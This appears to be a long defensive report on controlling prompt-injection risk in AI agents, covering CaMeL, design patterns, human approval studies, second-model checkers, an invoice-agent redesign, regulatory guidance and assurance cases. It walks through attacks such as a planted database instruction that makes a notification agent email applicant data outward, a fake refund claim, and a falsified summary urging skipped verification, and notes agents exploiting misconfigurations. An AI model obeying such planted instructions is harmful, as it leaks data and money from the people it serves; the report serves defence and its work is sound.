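CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested three agents, all running CaMeL. A user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service. The coordinator got the details from a database agent, had them summarised, and passed the summary to a notification agent. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator included it in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email.

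The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The instruction may not contain anything derived from a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model cannot read the values.

The test used 949 attack cases per model. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL's task completion rate was 3.2 points lower on average than that of separate CaMeL agents, and 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models. The zero success rate is weak evidence on its own, because the attacks were not adapted to the defence and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL. A better reason to trust multi-CaMeL is that a reviewer can inspect the software that keeps tool output out of the instructions.

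### Six restricted designs

CaMeL is an example of one of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to meet this standard reliably with current language models, so each pattern limits the tasks an agent can do.

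| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can do only what its developers foresaw |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside data | An attacker can still change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
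| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can get a wrong answer about itself |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools plans the work, and a model without tools reads the untrusted text | An attacker can corrupt any text that the second model writes |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before reading outside data, as in CaMeL | An attacker can still change the values the program uses |
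| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's words before the model writes its answer | Instructions hidden in the retrieved data can still reach the model |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that searches files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files and sends the email, instructions in a malicious file can make it send other files to an attacker. If a separate call reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, an attacker can at most get the malicious file sent to accounts, which they could also do by writing a fake invoice.

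The patterns and similar controls prevent different harms, so a company can't choose between them on cost alone. *CONTINUITY* (2026) points out that a permission may establish who can act without fixing where the money or data will go. Software that intercepts actions, the subject of OWASP's Agent Control Standard, may also be unable to judge an action because it lacks information about where a value came from.

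### When human approval works

Many designs leave the riskiest actions to a person. This control is useful only if the person notices a bad request, and recent evidence suggests that people often don't.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, with the rate falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real employee, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check. Real employees may well do better, but they would have to refuse several times as often before this kind of approval could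 count as a strong control.

Anthropic also found that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in ordinary use. This alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most prompts are harmless. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they seem to exercise judgement when they have something substantial to read.

Some approval prompts don't give users enough information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a script called `setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

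Having people set rules in advance does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who judged every action separately allowed about 40 per cent of those seven, while those who first wrote standing rules allowed about 60 per cent, mostly because they set the rules to "ask" and then approved the actions when asked. The agent overreached on its own, so the results may differ, and are probably no better, for requests that an attacker has designed to look harmless.

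Refusing an agent's request may not enforce the limit the user intended. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent then continued with another approach. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach still respected the intended limit. This is another reason to put rules at the system where the effect occurs, since they also apply to the agent's next approach.

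The studies suggest rarely asking people for approval and showing them in plain terms what an action will do. It also helps if they must check something the attacker could not have written before approving, for example by phoning a supplier on the number already on file. Reading the agent's explanation of a payment is not enough, because a hijacked agent may have written it to deceive. Even a careful reader can miss some attacks, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of confidential data hidden in an email as non-printing characters.

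### Checks by a second model

A company can also have a second model check each action before it takes effect. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks on attacks that unfold over several steps while the agent continues its normal work. In one attack, an agent correctly issued two refunds, but the response to the first contained a planted claim that an earlier refund had never arrived. The agent confirmed that the order, amount and payee matched genuine records, then sent a third refund of $3,612.59 for money the company had already repaid.

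Liu and colleagues' checker, PAA, breaks each pending action into parts and traces where each value came from and what guided each decision. It blocks the action if text that an attacker could have written had an unjustified effect. In a test on 3,112 actions using Claude Sonnet 5, PAA blocked 86 per cent of those that advanced an attack and 6 to 8 per cent of the rest. An earlier method, ARGUS, using the same model, blocked 44 to 47 per cent of the attacking actions and 16 to 33 per cent of the rest.

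Suppose the invoice agent makes 60,000 payments a year, 200 of which result from attacks, and the checker blocks 86 per cent of those 200 and 7 per cent of the rest. It would stop 172 attacks and miss 28. It would also block almost 4,200 legitimate payments, about 24 for every attack it stopped, so whoever reviewed the blocked payments might soon start approving them out of habit.

The false-block rate for routine payments could be much lower. *Measuring the Permission Gate* reports Anthropic's own figures for auto mode on real traffic, where it blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions and missed 17 per cent of dangerous ones. The paper's independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks found a significantly higher miss rate.

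Combining the two kinds of approval may add less protection than hoped. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers refused only 6 of those 116, or 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

A checker that reads the attacker's text can also be manipulated by it. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this danger by hiding the raw text from the checker, which receives the user's request, the proposed action and a cleaned record of earlier actions. It assesses whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the action serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match the request. If the action fails these checks, the agent gets one chance to correct itself.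 Attacks succeeded 0.65 per cent of the time, and the agents' task performance fell by only 1.45 per cent on average.

That is a much smaller drawback than CaMeL's, but the evidence for AgentVisor's security is weaker. Ying and colleagues tested only handwritten attacks, and *The Attacker Moves Second* showed how badly such results can mislead. Liu and colleagues also excluded attacks on the checker. OpenAI's guide says that a model's advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. A second model could reasonably look for suspicious payments below a limit, but it should not replace the limit.

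### The invoice agent, redesigned

Suppose the company's 60,000 payments a year come to £70m. About 3,000 are large, averaging £20,000, and the other 57,000 average £175. (These figures are invented.) Under the original design, an employee had to approve every payment the agent proposed, about 240 each working day, but the agent could edit bank details without approval. The company could change this as follows.

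| Task | New rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading email | A separate model call reads each email and returns only a supplier number, an invoice number, an amount and a due date | Software that rejects any other output |
| Matching invoices | The invoice must match an order and a delivery, and must not have been paid already | Ordinary software |
| Changing bank details | The agent cannot edit them, and an employee makes changes after phoning the supplier | Database permissions |
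| Choosing the account | Payments go only to the account that an employee has verified for that supplier | Payment system |
| Paying | Up to £5,000 per payment, and £5,000 per supplier each month, goes through without approval | Payment system |

The monthly cap stops a hijacked agent from getting round the per-payment limit with many small payments. The approval screen should show the order, the delivery record and the original invoice from the company's own systems, without the agent's comments.

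The most damage a hijacked agent can complete is now much smaller. It cannot send money to an account that no employee has verified. To profit directly, an attacker needs to control a verified supplier's account, and even then the company would lose at most £5,000 a month to that supplier without another approval. Given the earlier estimates of yearly loss, a sum of this size is easier to accept. An attacker who only wanted to cause damage could try to make the agent overpay many honest suppliers at once. A daily limit of £80,000 on all unapproved payments, about twice their usual daily total, would limit that damage.

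The rules also help the company detect attacks. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls can reveal an early attempt. The redesigned agent has no legitimate reason to edit bank details, so if the database blocks an attempt to do so, someone should investigate immediately.

### What an attacker could still do

An attacker who gets an instruction past the model would still have several options:

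- He could make the reader misstate an amount or a due date in his own email, or report that an invoice is missing its number. If he has taken over a real supplier's mailbox, he could delay that supplier's payments.
- A dishonest supplier could bill for work that nobody did. The software would reject the invoice unless the supplier had also obtained a false order and delivery record, perhaps with an employee's help.
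- He could send hundreds of invoices that need a person's attention, in the hope that tired employees will approve a bad one.
- If the company lets the agent answer suppliers' questions, he could try to make it include other suppliers' data in a reply. The company could prevent this by giving the model that writes the reply only the records of the supplier concerned, and by sending the reply only to the address on file.

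The hardest attack to stop is one that corrupts a summary a person relies on. Suppose the agent also writes a morning note for the accounts team about unusual emails. An attacker could make it report that Tom's Timber has changed banks and that a colleague has already phoned to confirm the new account. An employee who believes the note might skip the call and enter the attacker's account number. The database would accept the edit because the employee is allowed to make it, and the payment system would treat the account as verified. The company could require a record of the call before the database accepts any change, and could have the note quote suppliers' requests with their source instead of restating them as facts. Neither measure would help if the employee entered a false record because the note said the call had been made.

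### Is the agent still useful?

One objection is that companies buy AI agents to deal with the unexpected. If software fixes the steps and the model only fills in four fields, the company may have paid a lot for a system that only reads forms.

The objection is partly right, because the redesigned agent could not deal with a supplier who asks to split an invoice between two new accounts, and an employee would have to do it. But for this agent, the restrictions would probably save work overall. If suppliers change their bank details 2,000 times a year and each change takes ten minutes, handling the changes by hand takes about 333 hours, or roughly a fifth of one employee's working time. The number of payments that need approval, however, falls from 240 a day to about 12, assuming that few suppliers exceed the monthly total through small invoices. Those 12 account for six sevenths of the money,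 and an employee has time to check each one properly.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly argue that the choice and order of an email and calendar assistant's actions should rarely depend on what outsiders write. Fixing them in advance therefore makes the assistant only slightly less useful in most cases.

The objection is much stronger for agents that browse the web or write software, because they often can't know the next step until they have read something. CaMeL's losses on AssetOpsBench show how much worse even a strong model can perform when it has to follow a fixed plan. Limits that are too strict can also make security worse. OpenAI warns that people may turn to less governed tools if controls obstruct legitimate work. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code's users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A company could, as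 OpenAI also advises, start with narrow access and extend it as evidence accumulates that the limits work.

None of these designs work when the task itself requires following an outsider's instructions, as when an employee tells an agent to read a customer's email and do whatever the customer asks. The company can still limit which requests the agent may carry out and how much each may cost, but within those limits it has to trust the model's judgement about which instructions to follow.

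## What cyber agencies and financial supervisors have said they accept

A company that has restricted its agent still has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Several government bodies published guidance on agents in 2026 that could help it decide. All of it is advice, so ignoring it does not by itself break a law, although binding laws such as the GDPR may apply to the same agent. The authorities differ most on whether to limit agents to certain tasks or let each organisation assess the risk itself.

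### Low-risk tasks only

The strictest advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). The six are ASD's ACSC, which is Australia's cyber security centre, and five partners, including Britain's NCSC and the US agencies CISA and the NSA. They recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Until security practices, tests and standards mature, they say, organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly at times and should put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency gains.

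The agencies warn that current tests make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably, because results can change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions. If nobody can measure how often attacks will succeed, it makes sense to limit the damage they can do. In the coding tests of Claude Opus 5, results depended heavily on the attacking program, which supports this reasoning.

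One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the invoice agent. An organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and vendor correspondence, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The organisation is slow to notice because every action came from the agent's own account, which makes the logs look legitimate.

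The agencies would clearly reject the original invoice agent, which could edit any supplier's bank details. It is harder to say whether they would accept the redesigned one, because they do not define "low-risk". If they mean the risk before controls, the agent should not make payments at all, but if they mean the risk after controls, the redesigned agent might qualify because it can pay only verified accounts, up to £5,000 per supplier each month. Some of their other recommendations fit the second reading. For example, they want several agents to agree and a person to approve high-stakes actions, which would be pointless if agents never took part in them.

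The first reading is closer to the plain wording, though the agencies may intend it only for now. They advise starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks, then extending an agent's access and autonomy in phases. Under that advice, the company could first let the agent match invoices and prepare payments, then let it make small payments after some months of evidence. The agencies also suggest asking whether the task needs an agent. If most suppliers could enter their invoices in a web form, ordinary software could do the matching and no model would have to read their emails.

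### Uses that cannot tolerate the remaining risk

Five months earlier, David C had proposed a test that does not depend on a list of tasks. He wrote in a blog post that if a system's security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after mitigation, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". The word "may" leaves room for exceptions.

His test requires someone to know what the system can tolerate. He therefore wants the people who own the risk, as well as the security team, to understand that no product will remove it, and he tells buyers to beware of any vendor that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He thinks this is urgent because he fears that companies will put language models into most of their applications before they consider injection, as developers did with databases. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built unprotected databases into many websites, and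 it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults.

### Singapore's approach

Singapore sets no general limit on the tasks agents may be given. Its digital ministry, MDDI, announced the first version of its framework in January 2026 and described it as guidance (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA, the government regulator for telecoms and media, issued the current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in May, drawing on feedback from more than 60 companies.

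IMDA asks organisations to weigh the risks of each proposed use against its benefits. A risk's impact depends on how much error the task can tolerate, what sensitive data the agent can reach, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether someone can undo its actions. Its likelihood depends on factors such as the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the agent's exposure to outside systems, which IMDA links to prompt injection. The organisation should then restrict the agent, preferably through access controls rather than instructions in the prompt. Finally, it should determine whether the residual risk is "of a tolerable level and can be accepted".

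That last step is less formal than some summaries suggest. LatticeFlow AI's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a software vendor's digest, tells organisations to "formally accept" the residual risk. IMDA's own passage does not use the word "formally" or name anyone who should sign. It makes senior leaders responsible for deciding which uses to permit, so they are the natural people to accept the risk. But a company could follow IMDA's wording by holding an unrecorded discussion, and would then have little to show an auditor.

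IMDA does recommend limiting the tasks that particular products are used for. In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that launched with few security controls, it advises against using the software in its default configuration in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. This is much narrower than the Five Eyes limit, because a company could still use a better-protected agent for the same work.

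#### A company that scored its own risks

IMDA presents a case study of Dayos, an automation company that replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60 per cent of tickets without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes and the release of new software.

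The method is sensible, but one of its results is questionable. Dayos put password resets and access requests in the first group because it considers them low in severity and fully reversible. That may be true of honest mistakes, but an attacker who gained access to a confidential folder could copy its contents, and revoking his access would not undo that. The agent asks the user to confirm each proposal, which doesn't help if the attacker is posing as the user. Dayos audits a sample of these tickets afterwards, when the files may already have been copied. It may have other safeguards, such as identity checks, that the case study omits. Still, a company can follow a careful procedure and reach the wrong answer if it considers accidents but not attacks.

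### Which kind of limit works better

A limit based on task is simple to audit. The company lists its agents, what each one does and which tools it has, and the auditor looks for any that handle payments or sensitive data. Nobody has to estimate a probability, and the finding stays valid when attackers improve. An enthusiastic manager will also find it hard to argue for an exception, provided that the company has written down which tasks count as low-risk.

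Such a limit forbids some agents that good controls have made fairly safe, which gives companies less reason to build those controls. Companies also need to check that an agent is still within the limit after every change to its tools, such as when an employee connects a web summariser to his mailbox.

A limit based on assessed risk fits more uses because it accounts for controls, but it relies on estimates. In the earlier estimates for the invoice agent without a cap on losses, a tenfold error in each attacker's chance of success turned a tolerable yearly loss into an intolerable one. The company also sets its own tolerance, so managers who want the agent can adjust the estimate or the tolerance until the risk looks acceptable.

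The table shows how each approach would probably apply to the agents already discussed.

| Agent | Five Eyes limit | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser of public web pages | Allowed, while it has no access to private data | Allowed after a short assessment |
| Invoice agent that can edit bank details | Not allowed | Allowed only if the company can defend a large residual risk |
| Redesigned invoice agent | May prepare payments, but probably should not make them yet | Probably allowed |
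| Hospital agent whose orders a doctor confirms | Not allowed, because the data and the task are sensitive | Possible, if the hospital shows that doctors catch bad orders |

The redesigned invoice agent is the best argument for Singapore's approach. Its £5,000 cap on the loss per hijack keeps the expected loss well within what the company tolerates, even with the same error. An assessment is therefore more trustworthy when firm limits already keep the worst outcome small. For an agent without such limits, the Five Eyes rule is safer, because a company could be wrong by a factor of ten and not find out until it had lost the money.

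IMDA's text leaves it unclear whether the redesigned agent could make small payments without human approval. It lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but elsewhere describes agents that ask for approval only above a set amount. A company that allows small payments without approval should record why it chose its threshold.

### What American bank supervisors said

Banks already had official guidance on model risk, the losses that can follow from relying on a faulty model, such as one that predicts loan defaults. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the OCC, the federal agency that supervises national banks, replaced that guidance (OCC, 2026). The new version explicitly excluded generative and agentic AI, as the law firm Orrick (2026) reported. The exclusion left banks without the supervisors' usual advice on how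 to test and monitor a model when they use agents, though it did not forbid them to use agents. In September, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) described federal banking agencies as having spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, while attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4 with a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title refers to artificial intelligence, which an executive order of September 29 had told federal agencies to call "super intelligence".

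In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that a bank's controls could depend more on the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse than on how sophisticated the technology is, becoming stricter as those consequences grow. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This agrees with the earlier comparison of three agents with the same attack success rate.

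The OCC's framework creates no enforceable standards and no new regulatory expectations for banks, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Most of the framework's suggestions are things a bank "may" do. But examiners may use it to choose their questions, so a bank would be wise to have answers ready.

Several of the suggestions bear on prompt injection. A bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface (everything an attacker could try to exploit). It may classify uses partly by whether their effects can be reversed, and may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. It may also prepare for outside agents that contact the bank through its ordinary channels. Even if the bank secures its own agents, an attacker could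 hijack a customer's personal agent and use it to send a fraudulent payment request from a properly logged-in account.

#### No separate appetite for AI risk

The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not have to define a separate risk appetite for it. A bank can count losses from a hijacked payment agent as operational losses, alongside those from fraud and clerical mistakes. This lets the bank compare the agent with the clerk it replaces, and prevents it from excusing a large loss by placing it in a special category for new technology.

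The disadvantage is that a bank might never add up its exposure to a single attack. Suppose 40 departments each run an agent on the same model, and each agent has a 1 in 100 chance a year of a hijack that costs £100,000. Every department sees an expected loss of £1,000 and accepts it. The bank's expected loss is £40,000, which also looks modest, but one attack that works on all 40 agents would cost £4m. The OCC does not require banks to aggregate AI risk, but it suggests that internal reports may include concentrations. A bank could use such a report to list every agent that depends on the same model.

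### Europe and the Financial Stability Board

Less evidence is available outside the United States. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in October that American and European bank regulators were examining AI agents, the safeguards around them, and banks' ability to recover from serious disruption. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter for a similar account of regulators stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks. These reports are good evidence that supervisors are worried, but they give little indication of what a supervisor would accept, because a bank cannot hold a regulator to a concern reported through unnamed sources.

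An insurer-backed proposal has also gone to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The proposal does not commit the FSB to anything, and a bank should not cite it as the FSB's view.

### What banks are already doing

Banks are deploying AI before the standards have matured. The OCC's framework covers AI in credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service, and the OCC observes that banks keep using AI in ways nobody had previously contemplated. In a report earlier in the year, the OCC said it supports responsible innovation "such as through gen AI and agentic AI", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OCC Recommends Banks Sharpen AI Defense Tactics*.

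The US government is therefore giving banks two kinds of advice. CISA and the NSA want agents kept to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, while the OCC has written a framework for agents that may make payments and decide on credit. The two do not strictly conflict, because the OCC does not approve any particular use and also favours tighter controls where more is at stake. But a bank that followed the cyber agencies' advice literally would have few of the agents that the OCC's examiners are preparing to assess.

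One of IMDA's case studies describes a bank whose approach falls between these positions. Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, has to document where its customers' wealth came from. Its agents read tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, then draft a memo. The agents do narrow tasks, start only when a fixed workflow triggers them, and make no decisions. People review the work at critical points and give the final approval.

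This system would fail the Five Eyes test because a private customer's tax records are sensitive, though it follows much of the agencies' other advice on oversight and narrow tasks. The remaining danger is that a customer with something to hide could plant text in one of the documents they supply, so that the memo describes suspicious income as a routine dividend. The bank relies on the reviewer to catch this, and the reviewer would need to compare the memo with the original documents, not just check that it reads well.

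A bank can go beyond the Five Eyes advice without being careless, but it should record its reasons. If an attacker hijacks its agent, the victim's lawyers will point out that six government agencies had warned against such uses. The bank would have a better reply if its records showed that it had considered the warning and what limits it had put in place.

### NIST's unfinished controls for agents

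NIST maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for information systems. An *overlay* is a selection of those controls adapted to one type of system. An overlay for agents would give companies and auditors a shared list to check agents against, which neither the Five Eyes guidance nor Singapore's framework quite provides.

NIST has not yet published a control overlay for AI agents, so a vendor cannot accurately claim to comply with one. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, describes plans for five overlays, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. The page lists no draft for either kind of agent. Its latest update, on October 20, announced that the project had changed its name from COSAiS to COSIS.

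NIST's November draft on attacks is further along but has a different purpose. It classifies attacks on agents and the corresponding defences, and includes a new index of the attacks. NIST intends the classification to give later standards and practice guides a common language. A company could use it to check whether its tests have missed a type of attack, but a classification does not establish how much remaining risk is acceptable.

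### When a hijacking is not an "incident"

In October 2026, NIST's AI centre CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. It is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, though some of it may also apply to companies that deploy them. The three bodies define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, and a footnote adds that actions resulting from prompt injection count as instructed.

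It is therefore a control incident if the invoice agent sends supplier records to a stranger on its own initiative to help finish a task, but not if a planted email makes it send them.

The distinction is reasonable for a developer that wants to know how often its agents break rules on their own. It should count attacks separately because the remedies differ. A hijacking can still be a *cybersecurity incident* under NIST's older definition, which covers unauthorised threats to the confidentiality or integrity of information.

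The definition could mislead a company that adopted it as its only trigger for reporting. The company might have ten hijackings in a year and truthfully record no control incidents, and whoever accepted the risk could take that as evidence that the controls worked. The company also cannot tell at first which kind of event it is facing. Staff may see that records were sent outside the company long before they find the instruction that caused it, and they may never find it if the logs cut off long emails. Whichever kind of event it is, they should stop the agent and preserve the evidence before classifying it.

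The three bodies advise operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. This practice also helps against hijacking, because an attacker who takes over an agent can use that ability. The company should therefore test its payment limits and database permissions against a skilled intruder as well as an agent that makes mistakes.

### No official number

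The six Five Eyes agencies' recommendations include no figure for how often attackers may hijack an agent or how much money it may lose. David C gives no figure either, and IMDA leaves the tolerable level to each organisation. The OCC's framework includes an illustrative method for sorting agents into risk tiers, but it contains no enforceable standards and so sets no binding limit. A company that wants to defend its decision by citing an official tolerance will probably not find one.

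An official limit on attack success rates would be difficult to set, because the harm from a given rate can range from none to ruinous, depending on the agent. The authority would also have to specify the test, including the attacker's skill and number of attempts, and revise the test whenever attacks improved.

A limit on losses would be more practical. For example, a bank supervisor could cap how much an agent may pay out in a month without a person's approval. Its examiners could check the cap in the payment system without running an injection test.

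## Evidence that would support a claim of reasonable control

There is no official limit, so a company has to set its own and show that its agent stays within it. Engineers do this for dangerous equipment with an *assurance case*, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it, an argument connecting the two, and a list of findings that would defeat the claim. Operators of British offshore oil platforms, for example, have to submit a safety case to their regulator. The method also suits an AI agent, provided the company makes a claim that evidence can confirm or refute.

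### A claim that someone could disprove

"Resistant to prompt injection" is a poor claim because no finding clearly refutes it. If an attack succeeds, the vendor can reply that resistant does not mean immune. The company with the redesigned invoice agent can be more definite. It could claim that, in the version in use on 1 December 2026 and whatever the model outputs:

1. The agent cannot pay an account that no employee has verified.
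2. Without an employee's approval, the agent cannot pay any supplier more than £5,000 in 30 days, or all suppliers together more than £80,000 in a day.
3. The agent can send a supplier's records only to the address on file for that supplier.
4. If an attacker hijacks the agent, an employee will stop it within two working days.

These limits put a figure on the worst case. In two days, a hijacked agent could pay out at most

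2 × £80,000 = £160,000

without approval. The money would go to suppliers' verified accounts, so the company could ask for any overpayments back. An attacker who controlled one supplier's account could take £5,000.

The claim does not cover some attacks. An attacker could still trick an employee into verifying a false account, perhaps by corrupting the agent's morning note. An attacker who has taken over a supplier's mailbox will receive whatever the agent sends to that supplier. The company should list these exclusions beside the claim so that whoever accepts the risk knows about them.

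The argument for the payment limits has three premises:

- The payment system refuses every payment that breaks a limit.
- The agent has no other way to pay.
- The agent cannot change the limits or the list of verified accounts.

If all three premises are true, no email can make the agent exceed the limits. The second premise is the easiest to neglect. For instance, an unrestricted batch upload would make the argument fail even if no attacker had used it. A payment to an unverified account would disprove the claim, and learning that the testers had used last year's version would discredit the evidence.

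### The evidence, from strongest to weakest

| Evidence | How an auditor would test it | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Payment and database rules, with records of attempts to break them | Request forbidden payments and edits with the agent's own credentials | Any of them goes through |
| Inventory of tools and permissions | Compare it with what the credentials actually allow | A permission or payment route missing from the inventory |
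| Logs of every action | Trace payments from the bank statement back to the original emails | A payment with a missing step |
| Incident drills | Start one without warning | The agent can still pay after two working days |
| Records of approvals and refusals | Plant false invoices and false requests to change an account | Staff approve more of them than the company said they would |
| Adaptive attacks on the deployed configuration | Check the attackers' skill, time and target, and repeat some attacks | An attack that breaks a limit, or a test on a different version |
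| Retests after changes | Compare the dates of changes with the dates of tests | A relevant change that nobody tested |
| Signed and dated risk acceptance | Compare its tools, limits and losses with the current ones | It has expired, describes a different agent, or has the wrong signature |

The ranking depends mainly on how much each item would still prove if attackers improved or the model changed. A test of the payment rules stays valid until someone alters the payment system. Adaptive attacks rank lower because their failure may mean only that the attackers lacked skill. However, a single attack that breaks a limit defeats the claim. The risk acceptance comes last because it proves who made the decision but not that any control works.

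#### Testing the limits without an injection

Because the claim has to hold whatever the model outputs, a tester can check it without hijacking the model. The tester can use the agent's credentials to send requests to the payment system, as a completely hijacked agent would. The test takes a few days.

The tester should look for cases the rule's author did not consider. If the £5,000 allowance resets on the first of each month, the agent can pay a supplier £5,000 on 31 January and another £5,000 the next day. If the database lists a supplier twice, that supplier has two allowances. Either case would make the claim false, and the company would have to fix the rule or state a higher sum.

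The inventory has to come from the credentials, because a design document lists only the intended permissions. In the identity-checking system that Guda and colleagues deployed, the agents ended up with service accounts whose permissions far exceeded what any single task required, and access reviews then found permissions that nobody could justify. They attribute this to access-management systems that assume each user is an employee with defined duties. An auditor of the invoice agent should therefore check the agent's account permissions in the database rather than rely on the project team's answer.

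For records, the inventory must also specify which data the agent can read. *Cybersecurity Recommendations for Securing AI Agents* (2026), from ISACA, the professional body for IT auditors, includes a set of controls, a secure-by-default checklist and a guide to classifying and handling data. The company could use the guide to decide which supplier records need the strictest limits, and the checklist to look for gaps in its inventory. A completed checklist would not prove that any limit works.

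#### Reconstructing each payment

Guda and colleagues learned that logging their system's tool calls was not enough, because nobody could connect the logs to the decisions that followed. The system had cut a manual process from several days to less than a day in about four in five cases. In another failure, an outdated policy remained in the agents' document store, so they kept demanding extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. Internal audit found both problems, which adversarial testing had missed.

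They conclude that an institution must be able to use a single case number to reconstruct which factors produced the outcome and whether every policy the agent applied was current and approved. They recommend recording the messages between agents when several share the work, because a log of each model's calls does not show which document affected which decision. They also prove, within a formal model, that a check of these records passes exactly the cases that satisfy their five rules for agents. The proof applies only to recorded events, so it gives no protection if the software fails to record one.

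For the invoice agent, each payment's record should contain the original email, the four fields the reading model returned, the matching order and delivery, the version of the matching rules, the request to the payment system and its response, and any approval. The auditor should trace payments from the bank statement back to the log, because a sample drawn from the log would miss any payment that was never logged. The auditor should also trace some emails from the mail server forward to the log, to check whether the agent read any without leaving a record.

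Complete records rank high as evidence because they cover every day of the year, whereas a test covers only the day it was run. But they do not stop a theft, and if nobody compares them with the bank statement until the annual audit, a hijack could go unnoticed for months.

#### Testing the people

An approval log is weak evidence by itself. If staff approved all 3,000 of last year's large payments, the payments may all have been genuine, or nobody may have read them. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused fewer than one in seven clearly dangerous commands, yet a log of their approvals would have looked normal.

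The company can test the phone check by planting false requests. Suppose it claims that the check catches at least 19 in 20 fraudulent changes of bank details. If staff catch all of 59 planted requests, the result supports the claim with 95 per cent confidence. Spread over a year, 59 requests is little more than one a week, among 2,000 genuine changes. The planted requests should be as convincing as a skilled criminal's, and some should come with a note from the agent saying that a colleague has already phoned.

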